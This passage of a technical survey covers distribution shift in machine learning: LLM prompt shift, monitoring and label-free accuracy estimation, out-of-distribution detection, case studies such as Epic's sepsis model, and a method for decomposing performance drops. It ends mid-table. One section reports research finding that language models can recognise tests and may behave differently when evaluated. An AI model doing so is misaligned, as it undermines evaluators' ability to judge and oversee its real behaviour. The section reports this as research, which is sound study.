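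LENS, the framework in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026), compares each model with a reference model fine-tuned on prompts from the test period, user group or location. It uses English prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three small open models on 27 sets of prompts, which gave 81 models, and tested them in 192 combinations of training and test conditions. In each combination, GPT-4o judged which of the two models gave the better answer on 100 prompts.

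| What differed | Combinations | Similarity of prompts | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

On average, the models lost 73% of the comparisons. A slightly worse answer counts as a full loss, so this does not mean that quality fell by 73%. Losses tended to increase with the delay, but the effect of time was modest, which the average does not show.

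The MAUVE similarity score is near 1 for matching sets of prompts and averaged 0.96 for random samples. By this measure, user groups differed less than time periods did, yet the models lost about twice as often across user groups. A small measured change in the inputs therefore does not guarantee a small drop in performance. However, the very lopsided results for user groups may have another cause. Seegmiller and Preum kept the reference model's training prompts separate from the test prompts, but they also describe heavy users as sending variations of the same template. If such variations appeared in both sets, the reference model had trained on variations of the test prompts. Holding out whole users within each group would remove this advantage.

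In the driving test with many irrelevant road users, the error in predicted final positions was on average 21% higher on held-out scenes than on validation scenes, compared with 0.6% higher under a random split. Navarro and colleagues compare each model with the same model trained on the random split, but the two versions are tested on different scenes, so some of the increase may occur because the held-out scenes are harder. They could check this by testing the random-split version on the held-out scenes that were not in its training data.

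### Does accuracy in training predict accuracy in deployment?

Many developers choose the model with the best held-out accuracy on the training distribution. Early evidence supports this. In the replication by Recht and colleagues, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and straight lines summarized the results well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

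*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found strong correlations between accuracy before and after a shift for many models on image collections, satellite images and wildlife photographs. The correlations were weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for tissue slides from different hospitals. Gardner and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 for tabular data, but this figure pools 15 tasks and may partly reflect that some tasks are easier than others both before and after the shift.

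A model can perform poorly after a shift even when the line fits perfectly. By the equations above, a model with 80% accuracy on the original images would fall to 62.5% on the new CIFAR-10 images or 68.6% on the new ImageNet images. A developer needs labelled cases from the new conditions to know which line applies. The line is also little help in choosing between models with similar scores. On the loan data, the foundation models scored between 0.70 and 0.74 before the shift, and the two that scored best afterwards were TabICL models with only moderate scores before it.

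Higher accuracy in training can even mean lower accuracy in deployment. In the earlier two-feature example, feature B matches the outcome 90% of the time in training and 20% in deployment, while feature A matches it 75% of the time in both. Suppose a model follows B in a random share t of cases and A in the rest. Its error rate is 0.25 − 0.15t in training and 0.25 + 0.55t in deployment, so each percentage point of accuracy gained in training by increasing t lowers deployment accuracy by about 3.7 points.

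*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports a similar reversal with images. In one experiment, the color of handwritten digits was related to their labels, but less strongly in the test data. Models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also did better on the test data when few training labels were wrong, but did worse when more were wrong. The same happened with satellite images, but stopping training before the model fitted all the wrong labels restored the usual pattern. Because the researchers arranged these conditions, the experiments do not show how common reversals are, but they give developers with unreliable labels a reason to be wary of models that fit the training data perfectly.

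### When a language model recognizes the test

A test of a language model is also a poor guide to its behavior in deployment if the prompts contain signs of a test that real users' prompts lack and the model responds to those signs. Models can often detect the difference. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Needham and colleagues in which leading models told transcripts of tests from those of real use better than chance, though not as well as people did. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier applied to the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from deployment prompts, with a ROC-AUC above 0.7 for every model.

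*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that recognizing a test and behaving differently in it can diverge substantially in open models. When behavior does change, test results can make a model look better or worse than it would be in deployment. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. The developer of a model called Beam checked for this problem by counting how often the model mentioned being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives similar rates for safety tests and real traffic, except in tests where users try to trick the model into breaking its rules. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Comparing the model's behavior on the test prompts with its behavior on similar requests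 from real users is a more direct check.

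## Detecting shift and estimating accuracy in deployment

After a model is released, the person responsible for it needs to know whether the data have changed and whether the model has got worse. One can happen without the other. The home visits at hospital B raised the error rate of A's rule by three points, although the mix of patients was the same as at A. The mix can also change without affecting the error rate, for instance when a hospital admits more men and the model works equally well for both sexes.

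Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose a separate statistical test for each question. The test for changed data starts from the hypothesis that P and Q are the same. The test for a worse model starts from the hypothesis that the performance drop is within a tolerance τ:

R_Q(f) − R_P(f) ≤ τ

A shift that breaks this condition is a harmful shift. A review cited by Dolin and colleagues found that only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

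### Testing for a change in the inputs

The population stability index, which is common in banking, compares one input at a time. The analyst sorts its values into bins and computes

PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) ln(q_i / p_i),

where p_i and q_i are the shares of training and deployment cases in bin i. If a yes-or-no input moves from a 50/50 split to 70/30, the index is 0.2 × ln 1.4 − 0.2 × ln 0.6 = 0.17. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as minor and values above 0.25 as major. The rule ignores sample size, which matters a good deal. With ten bins and 100 cases in each sample, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18.

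The index also misses changes in how inputs occur together. In the two-feature example, where feature B matches the outcome 90% of the time in training and 20% in deployment, each feature is 0 in half of all cases and 1 in the rest, both before and after the shift, so the index is zero for both features. But the share of cases in which the two features agree falls from 70% to 35%. An analyst who thought to track agreement as a separate input would get an index of 0.51.

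Testing each input separately can miss a change in the correlation between inputs, even with a large sample. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) drew 50,000 cases from each of two distributions that differed only in the correlation between two inputs, which was 0 in one and 0.2 in the other. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, found no significant difference in either input (p = 0.33 and 0.60). They detected the change by comparing how much each input contributed to the model's predictions. This method also avoids alarms about inputs that the model does not use.

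A kernel two-sample test compares all the inputs together. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two cases are, and the test statistic, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is

MMD² = (average similarity within the old data) + (average similarity within the new data) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new).

If nothing has changed, an old case resembles new cases as much as it resembles other old ones, and the terms cancel. In the two-feature example, two cases have a similarity of 1 if they match on both features, ½ if they match on one and ¼ if they match on neither. Then MMD² = 0.5725 + 0.5681 − 2 × 0.5550 = 0.031. To test whether chance could produce a value this large, the analyst pools the cases, splits them at random many times, and recomputes the statistic for each split.

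Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and measure its accuracy on held-out inputs, half old and half new. If the distributions are the same, its accuracy can exceed 50% only by chance. In the two-feature example, the best classifier relies on whether the features agree. With 200 held-out inputs, its accuracy of 67.5% would be about five standard errors above chance. The inputs that the classifier labels new with the most confidence also help show what has changed.

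The best-known comparison of these methods is *Failing Loudly* by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018). They altered sets of small images of digits and objects, for example by adding noise, rotating the images or removing most of one class, and counted how often each test detected the shift at a 5% significance level.

| Test | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities from the existing model, one at a time | 47% | 70% | 79% |
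| Predicted classes from the existing model | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier that tells old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Kernel test on raw images | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Kernel test on compressed images | 43% | 61% | not run |

Testing the probabilities that the deployed model already produces did best, and it needs the least extra work. The two-feature example suggests why probabilities work better than predicted classes. The best training predictor always follows B, so it predicts each class half the time both before and after the shift. But it gives its answer a probability of 96% when the features agree and 75% when they do not, so the share of very confident answers halves after the shift. The ranking in the table comes from simulated changes to two image collections and may not hold elsewhere. All the methods were also less reliable when only 10% of the new images were altered.

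### Repeated checks and harmless changes

A test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single run. If a hospital runs the test every week on fresh data and the distribution never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 93%. Adding each week's cases to a growing sample does not solve the problem, because an analyst who keeps applying the usual 5% cutoff will almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually.

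Sequential tests control the chance of raising any false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. A crude version gives check number t a false-alarm rate of 5% / (t(t + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first check and 0.83% for the second. These rates add up to 5% over an unlimited number of checks, but later checks need increasingly strong evidence to raise an alarm. Better sequential methods use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with a stated probability. The operator can then check the results after every case and stop at any time.

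Sequential tests can still raise alarms about real shifts that are too small to matter. Suppose the share of men among a hospital's patients rises from 50% to 51%. With 1,000 patients in each period, this change is less than half a standard error, and a test is unlikely to detect it. With 100,000, it is about 4.5 standard errors, and a test will almost certainly detect it. Yet if the model is wrong for 20% of men and 15% of women, the shift raises its overall error rate by only 0.05 percentage points.

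Rabanser and colleagues' tests detected two harmless shifts in real datasets. In COIL-100, a collection of photographs of objects on a turntable, they used one half of the rotation as old data and the other half as new. Their tests flagged the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests also found a difference between the original training and test images of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

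To judge whether the shift was harmful, they labeled the images that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently called new, and measured the model's accuracy on those. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. It is a good way to check for problems quickly, but the most unusual images are not a random sample, so the model's error rate on them can exaggerate the overall rise in errors.

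### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Any monitor without outcomes calculates its alarm from the inputs and from models applied to them. If P(X) and Q(X) are the same, the alarm is as likely after the shift as before it, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate and it does no better than chance. The home visits at hospital B caused this kind of shift because they changed what happened to patients after discharge but did not change the discharge records.

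It is therefore safer to test performance whether or not a test for changed data has found something. Dolin and colleagues suggest testing performance after such a test has found a change. One of their tests for changed data uses outcomes and could catch the home visits, but a hospital that has too few outcomes for it and relies on inputs alone would miss the change and never check performance.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

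The simplest label-free estimate of accuracy is average confidence, the mean probability that the model gives to the class it chooses. For a calibrated model, this equals the accuracy. Since models are often miscalibrated, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, use only the change in confidence:

estimated deployment accuracy = held-out accuracy − (average confidence on held-out cases − average confidence on deployment cases)

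In tests on image classifiers with shifts such as sketches, artistic renditions and video frames, distances between distributions, including the maximum mean discrepancy, did not predict accuracy reliably. A regression on the difference in a classifier's average confidence between the original and shifted data predicted accuracy with about half the error of the alternatives.

In the two-feature example, the model's average confidence in training is 0.70 × 96.4% + 0.30 × 75% = 90%, which equals its accuracy. In deployment, average confidence falls to 0.35 × 96.4% + 0.65 × 75% = 82.5%, but true accuracy falls to 20%. The estimate is wrong because the model's probabilities describe P(Y|X) in training, and the shift has changed P(Y|X).

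Confidence-based estimates also tend to overstate accuracy. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, found that average confidence gave an error estimate at least as high as the true error for only 12% of the shifts they tried. The best of the other confidence-based methods did so for 30%. The overstatement grew as true accuracy fell, which is when an operator most needs a reliable estimate.

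Rosenfeld and Garg instead train a second model, the critic, to agree with f on training inputs and disagree with it as often as possible on deployment inputs. Apart from a margin for sampling error, their bound is

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + (disagreement with the critic under Q − disagreement under P).

The critic was built to disagree with f. If even it cannot disagree much more in deployment, then the true outcomes, which did not arise for that purpose, probably do not either, though this remains an assumption. In tests on eleven image collections, the bound held for 99% of shifts when the critic used the model's final outputs, and was off by 15 points on average. When the critic used all the model's internal features, the bound always held but was off by 28 points. With outputs only, the bound held for 75% of shifts when engineers had trained the model to make training and deployment inputs look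 alike, because such training leaves the critic less information to use.

For the two-feature model, the best critic follows A, and the bound on the deployment risk is 0.45, the same as the Ben-David bound without λ. The true risk of 0.80 is again far higher.

*D3M* is a method that uses disagreement to raise an alarm instead of estimating the error. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, describe it in three steps:

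1. Engineers train the model with a last layer that gives a distribution of possible scores for each input, so that they can sample many alternative sets of predictions.
2. They draw a small batch of held-out inputs from the training distribution and record the largest share of the batch on which any sampled set differs from the model's usual predictions. Repeating this for many batches shows how much disagreement is normal.
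3. In deployment, they compute the same figure for a batch of new inputs and raise an alarm if it is above, say, the 90th percentile of the normal values. This corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

The method does not need the training data after release, which is convenient when those data are patient records. The table shows how often the method detected shifts that are known to reduce accuracy.

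| Shift | 10 new inputs | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| New images that replicate CIFAR-10 | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% |

An older method, Detectron, which must keep the training data and retrain models for each check, detected 82%, 83% and 96% of these shifts with 50 inputs. D3M's detection rate with 50 inputs also varied widely on the heart disease records, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. A test on hospital records was more encouraging. A model trained on patients from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days hardly got worse in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When the researchers trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to other ages, its performance fell and D3M detected the drop.

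The theory behind D3M assumes that the rule linking inputs to outcomes is the same in deployment as in training, which excludes concept shift. To conclude that more disagreement means more errors, Nguyen and colleagues also require the disagreement rate to rise by at least twice the sum of the model's training error and an upper bound on the total variation distance between P and Q. No actual shift can meet this condition, because the probability of any event, including disagreement, can rise by at most the total variation distance. Only the experiments therefore support treating a D3M alarm as a sign of errors.

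Recent work has improved label-free estimates, but they are still imprecise. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared methods on 18 image test sets. The average gap between estimated and true error rates was 6.5 points for their own method, 6.7 for the best older method and 14.9 for the worst method. Their method mixes the model's predictions with those of CLIP, a general-purpose image model, and checks the model against the mixture. When they replaced CLIP with random numbers, the gap rose only to 8.1 points, so CLIP's knowledge accounts for a modest part of the result. An average gap of 6.5 points is twice the rise in error that hospital B would want to detect.

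### Correcting the estimate with a few labels

A small number of true outcomes can remove the bias from such estimates. Suppose a second model guesses the outcomes of many unlabelled deployment cases, and the deployed model disagrees with 8% of the guesses. The operator then obtains true outcomes for a random sample of deployment cases. In this sample the guesses suggest an error rate of 9%, but the deployed model is actually wrong for 15%. The guesses understate the error by six points, so the corrected estimate is

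8% + (15% − 9%) = 14%.

To see why this works in general, let u be the true loss on a case and ũ the loss calculated from the guessed outcome. The estimate is the average of ũ over the unlabelled cases plus the average of u − ũ over the labelled ones. Both samples come from Q, so its expected value is

E_Q[ũ] + E_Q[u] − E_Q[ũ] = E_Q[u] = R_Q(f).

The guesses cancel out, however bad they are. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

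The quality of the guesses does affect precision. With n labelled and N unlabelled cases, the variance of the estimate is Var(u − ũ)/n + Var(ũ)/N. In the example, with n = 200 and N = 10,000, the labelled cases alone would give an estimate of 15% with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If every error the guesses suggest is real, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.7 points. If the suggested errors are unrelated to the real ones, the standard error is 3.2 points, and the operator would do better to use the labelled cases alone.

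Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, therefore multiply ũ by a weight, which they set from earlier data according to how well the guesses have tracked the true losses. They put the estimate into a sequential monitor that Podkopaev and Ramdas designed for labelled data. It raises an alarm when

lower bound on the average deployment risk > upper bound on the training risk + τ.

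The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, so the operator can check it at every step while the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the kind of shift or the quality of the guesses.

In the experiments, one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases arrived at each step. As noise in a stream of images increased, the average risk passed the tolerated level at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only the labels. A monitor without labels never raised one. When a language model began to receive harder questions, the risk passed the limit at step 280, and the prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for the labels-only monitor. Better guesses for the unlabelled cases led to earlier alarms, at step 450 with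 guesses from GPT-4.1 and step 509 with those from a small open model. The improvement over using labels alone was useful but moderate. Most tests allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%, and a stricter limit would mean longer delays.

The guarantee also makes the alarm less sensitive. Suppose hospital A measured its 17.5% error rate on 10,000 held-out patients. By Hoeffding's inequality, the upper bound at 95% confidence is 18.7%. With a tolerance of two points, the alarm threshold is 20.7%, so the actual rate of 20.5% at B would probably never trigger the alarm, even though the three-point rise exceeds the tolerance. With 100,000 held-out patients, the threshold would be 19.9%, and the alarm would eventually go off.

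The labelled cases must be a random sample of the deployment cases. A bank that learns about repayment only from the applicants it approved does not have such a sample. The monitor also averages over the whole period since release, so a long good record can hide a recent failure. If the error rate is 10% for 1,000 days and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 333 days to rise by five percentage points. Operators who worry about sudden failures should also monitor a recent window and allocate part of the false-alarm limit to it.

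### Scoring single inputs

All of these methods work on a batch or a stream. An operator may also want to stop a single strange input before anyone acts on the prediction, and can use an out-of-distribution score to rate each input. One common score is the highest class probability, with low values treated as suspicious. Another is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the input's features inside the network lie from the center of the nearest class, relative to the usual spread. The operator picks a threshold that lets most ordinary inputs pass.

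Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that it is misconceived to detect out-of-distribution inputs from a model's class probabilities or feature distances. A low class probability means that the model does not clearly favor one known class, and a large distance means that the input's features are unusual. Neither measures the probability that the input came from a different distribution. Training a network to separate cats from dogs does not require it to learn what distinguishes both from airplanes, so it may confidently classify an airplane as a cat.

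Their experiments show both kinds of mistake. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with a ROC-AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing, because the network's features for dogs and cats overlapped. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, when the score came from the class probabilities or similar outputs, thresholds that passed 95% of ordinary images also passed more than 60% of foreign ones. Ordinary images that contain several objects often received suspicious scores.

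Li and colleagues go through the usual remedies and find a problem with each:

- Larger models trained on more data do better, but even the largest one they tested had features that a classifier trained on both ordinary and foreign images could not fully separate.
- Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the model's parameters. This uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, while foreign inputs remain as foreign as before.
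- Training the model to be unsure about a set of outliers cost it more than 10% of its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images.
- An extra class for "anything else" works only for outliers like those in training. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers, recognized bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice.
- A model of P(X) gives the probability of x among ordinary inputs. Whether x is foreign depends also on its probability among foreign inputs, which nobody has specified.

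The criticism is convincing if the goal is to recognize new kinds of input. It matters less if the goal is to find likely errors, since an ambiguous photograph from a familiar source may also deserve a second look. The confident mistakes are the serious problem for both goals. Before relying on a score, the operator should collect examples of strange inputs that could plausibly occur and measure how many the score catches. For tabular data, a simple range check may work better. For example, if a hospital's model was trained only on adults, a rule can flag every patient under 18.

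Even a perfect score for flagging new inputs one at a time would miss the shift in the two-feature example, because all four combinations of features occur in training. Only the frequencies of the combinations and their relation to the outcome have changed.

### A monitoring plan

For every case, the log should hold the inputs as the model received them, the output probabilities, the model version, the time and the site. It should also record what staff did in response, because a follow-up call can prevent the readmission the model predicted. Outcomes go into the log with the date they became known. If they take long to arrive, an earlier outcome can serve as a provisional substitute. Dolin and colleagues mention using 30-day readmission in place of 90-day readmission, and warn that such substitutes can become less reliable over time.

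The number of labels to buy depends on the smallest rise in risk that matters. For a single test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, it is roughly

n = 6.2 × r(1 − r) / d²,

where r is the usual error rate and d is how far the rise exceeds the tolerance. With r = 17.5%, this comes to about 9,000 labels for one point, 1,000 for three points and 360 for five. Sequential monitoring needs more. Good guesses from a second model reduce the number, by about half in the favorable case above.

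Sampling from the groups most likely to be affected can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. At hospital B, the error rate rises from 40% to 70% among patients with three or more admissions and does not change for anyone else. About 20 labelled patients from that group would be enough to detect the rise, compared with about 1,000 drawn from all patients. A sensible plan therefore divides the labelling budget between a random sample of all cases and extra random samples from groups that a known change could affect. When estimating the overall error rate, the analyst has to weight each group by its share of all cases. The random sample of all cases should continue even when no change is suspected, because it is the only part of the plan that can reveal an unexpected concept shift.

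The operator should fix the triggers before release:

| Signal | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values, or values outside the training range | Any clear rise | Check the data supply and send the affected cases to a person |
| Distribution of inputs and output probabilities | A sequential test is positive and the change exceeds a preset size | Buy more labels, starting with the cases that look new |
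| Label-free accuracy estimate | A fall larger than the method's usual error | Buy more labels |
| Overall risk from random labels | The lower bound exceeds the training bound plus the tolerance | Declare a harmful shift, look for the cause and decide whether to limit or replace the model |
| Risk in a chosen group | The same test, with a tolerance for that group | The same, for that group |

The formal alarms share one false-alarm limit. If the hospital accepts a 5% chance of ever declaring a harmful shift by mistake, it could allot 2% to the alarm for overall risk and 0.75% to the alarm for each of four groups. Signals that only prompt the hospital to collect more labels can have looser limits, since a false alarm there does little harm.

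Finally, the operator can test the monitor before relying on it. One way is to replay old records with a known fault added, such as a changed unit of measurement or a lower return rate in one group, and count the cases and labels that pass before the alarm. If the alarm would take eight months and the hospital can tolerate the fault for only one, the hospital needs to collect more labels, accept more false alarms or use the model more narrowly.

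## Finding the cause of a loss in accuracy

After an alarm, the operator knows that the model's measured accuracy has fallen but not why. The remedy depends on the cause. Retraining may restore accuracy after a change in treatment, but it is the wrong response if a laboratory has merely switched units. Sometimes only the way people measure the model's performance has changed.

### Four well-known failures

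Epic Systems, which supplies record software to more than half of US hospitals, built a model that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model is based on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found a ROC-AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Epic's own figures were 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*).

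In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) warn that buyers often cannot rely on a vendor's results. They cite a sepsis prediction model that missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all inpatients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalizations, so in every 1,000 the model raised about 180 alerts, of which about 23 were for patients with sepsis, and missed about 47 other patients who had it.

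Distribution shift is only one of several explanations for a loss in accuracy. Epic and the Michigan researchers measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but considers its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes alone, too imprecise. The researchers also left out scores from after a clinician had intervened, which matters because the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a high score afterwards may be accurate but is of little use.

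Michigan's patients may also have been harder to classify. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a later study, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Or the relation between the records and sepsis, P(Y|X), may have differed from the one in the training data. A new definition of sepsis also changes P(Y|X), by changing which patients are labeled as having it, but in that case the hospital needs to decide which definition it wants before retraining the model.

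A model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how the outcome is defined and which patients are included. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters at hospitals in Massachusetts. For the same patients and scores, the ROC-AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. The choice of patients mattered even more. Under the definition that gave 0.89 for all encounters, the ROC-AUC was only 0.75 for patients who came through the emergency department and stayed in hospital. Most of the other encounters were emergency visits that ended in discharge. Hardly any of those patients had sepsis, and the model could easily give them low scores.

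These differences of 0.09 and 0.14 are similar in size to the gap of 0.13 to 0.20 between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Version 2 is a different model, so the differences can't establish how much of that gap has the same cause. They still show that a fall in a published score is weak evidence of a shift unless both scores were calculated with the same definition and for the same kind of patient.

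*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Epic's sepsis model on the same patients at four health systems. Version 1 had a ROC-AUC between 0.65 and 0.84, and version 2 between 0.82 and 0.92. For version 2, Epic changed the type of model, responded to the criticisms of version 1, and let each hospital tune the model on its own records. Because Epic made these changes at the same time, the comparison cannot show which one helped.

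Differences between hospitals remained even after local tuning. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a cutoff score of 14 and another a cutoff of 37. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the way these scores were counted also affected the results. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, the ROC-AUC was 0.90 with one result per patient encounter and 0.76 with every score counted separately. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, earlier tests of version 1 gave ROC-AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. Differences in counting may account for part of this range.

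The cause is clearer in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), in which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from some hospital systems and tested them on X-rays from others. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on images from other hospital systems. One network, trained on images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health, had a ROC-AUC of 0.93 on held-out images from those two sources and 0.82 on images from Indiana University.

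To find out why, the researchers trained a network to identify the hospital system from the image, and it was almost always right. Knowing the hospital system was very useful for predicting pneumonia in training, because 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking for signs of disease, would have had a ROC-AUC of 0.86 on the combined test set but would be useless at a third hospital. Recognizing the hospital may not explain the entire drop, since the institutions also labelled pneumonia differently.

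Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu levels in the United States from how often people made certain searches. In early 2013, its estimate of the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness was more than double the figure reported by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. David Lazer and colleagues compared the two series in *Science* in 2014 and found that Google's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. They suggested two main causes. Google's engineers had searched through 50 million terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points, so some terms probably matched by chance or because they were also popular in winter. Google had also changed its search service, for instance by suggesting related searches, which could make flu searches more common without any change in flu.

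Picking search terms that match the training data by chance is overfitting, which causes errors even if nothing changes after training. The new search suggestions caused a concept shift. Lazer and colleagues could not measure how much overfitting and concept shift each contributed to the errors, partly because Google had not published the search terms.

In 2019, Bret Nestor and colleagues studied intensive care records from a Boston hospital that had replaced its record system in 2008. They trained models on earlier years to predict deaths and long stays, then tested them on each later year. Performance fell abruptly when the system changed. The new system stored the same measurements under different codes, so a model that relied on the old codes lost much of its information. When the researchers grouped the codes by meaning, so that heart rate was the same variable in both systems, much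 of the drop disappeared. This is good evidence that the new codes had caused it. No one has tested the explanations in the sepsis case separately in this way.

### Splitting the drop into three parts

Once the operator has ruled out differences in definitions, patient selection and record codes, the next step is to find which factor of the joint distribution caused the drop in accuracy. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, describes a method for this called distribution shift decomposition (DISDE). It requires enough labelled deployment cases to evaluate the model, which is fewer than would be needed to train a new one.

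Let r_P(x) be the model's expected loss on cases with input x under P, and r_Q(x) the same under Q. If P(Y|X) has changed, these may differ, but we can compare them only for inputs that occur under both distributions. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a shared input distribution, S, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both settings:

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The performance drop then has three parts:

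R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = (E_S[r_P(X)] − R_P(f)) + (E_S[r_Q(X)] − E_S[r_P(X)]) + (R_Q(f) − E_S[r_Q(X)])

- Harder familiar cases: the change in loss when the inputs move from P to S and P(Y|X) stays as it was in training.
- Changed relation: the change in loss when P(Y|X) moves from training to deployment and the inputs stay at S.
- Unfamiliar cases: the change in loss when the inputs move from S to Q under the new P(Y|X). Inputs that were rare or missing in training have the most influence here.

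No one has a sample from S, but a domain classifier makes it possible to imitate one. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take training-side cases that the model was not fitted to, and labelled cases from deployment. Compute the average loss on each set.
2. Train a classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that an input x came from deployment.
3. If the two sets are equally large, weight each training-side case by π(x) and each deployment case by 1 − π(x). If deployment cases make up a share α of the total, divide both weights by (1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x)).
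4. Compute the weighted average loss on each set. These averages estimate E_S[r_P(X)] and E_S[r_Q(X)].
5. Subtract neighboring averages to get the three parts, and repeat the procedure on random resamples of the data to estimate the margins of error.

The weights are higher for cases that the classifier can't easily assign to one hospital, because a case that could only have come from hospital A gives no information about how the model performs on the same kind of patient elsewhere.

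Suppose hospital D has the same home visits as hospital B and the same mix of sicker patients as hospital C. The table shows how often A's rule is wrong for each group.

| Admissions in the past year | Share at A | Share at D | π(x) | Share in S | Error at A | Error at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 0.33 | 45% | 10% | 10% |
| One or two | 30% | 40% | 0.57 | 38% | 25% | 25% |
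| Three or more | 10% | 30% | 0.75 | 17% | 40% | 70% |

The rule's error rate is 17.5% at A and 34.0% at D, a rise of 16.5 points. With the shared mix of patients, it would be 20.8% under A's return rates and 25.8% under D's. Harder familiar cases therefore account for 3.3 points of the rise, the changed relation for 5.0 and unfamiliar cases for 8.2.

The term "unfamiliar" is a little misleading here, because A has patients in all three groups. Frequent patients count as unfamiliar only because they are less common at A. The home visits also raise the unfamiliar part, because it is calculated using D's return rates. Without the visits, D's error rate would be 25% and the unfamiliar part would be only 4.2 points.

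### Results on census data and satellite images

Cai and colleagues first tested the method on shifts whose causes they knew. In one, the accuracy of the employment model mentioned earlier fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland. They had deliberately left education out of the model's inputs. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, so people with the same recorded inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states.

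The table gives the attributions for this and their other experiments, in percentage points of accuracy lost.

| Experiment | Harder familiar cases | Changed relation | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
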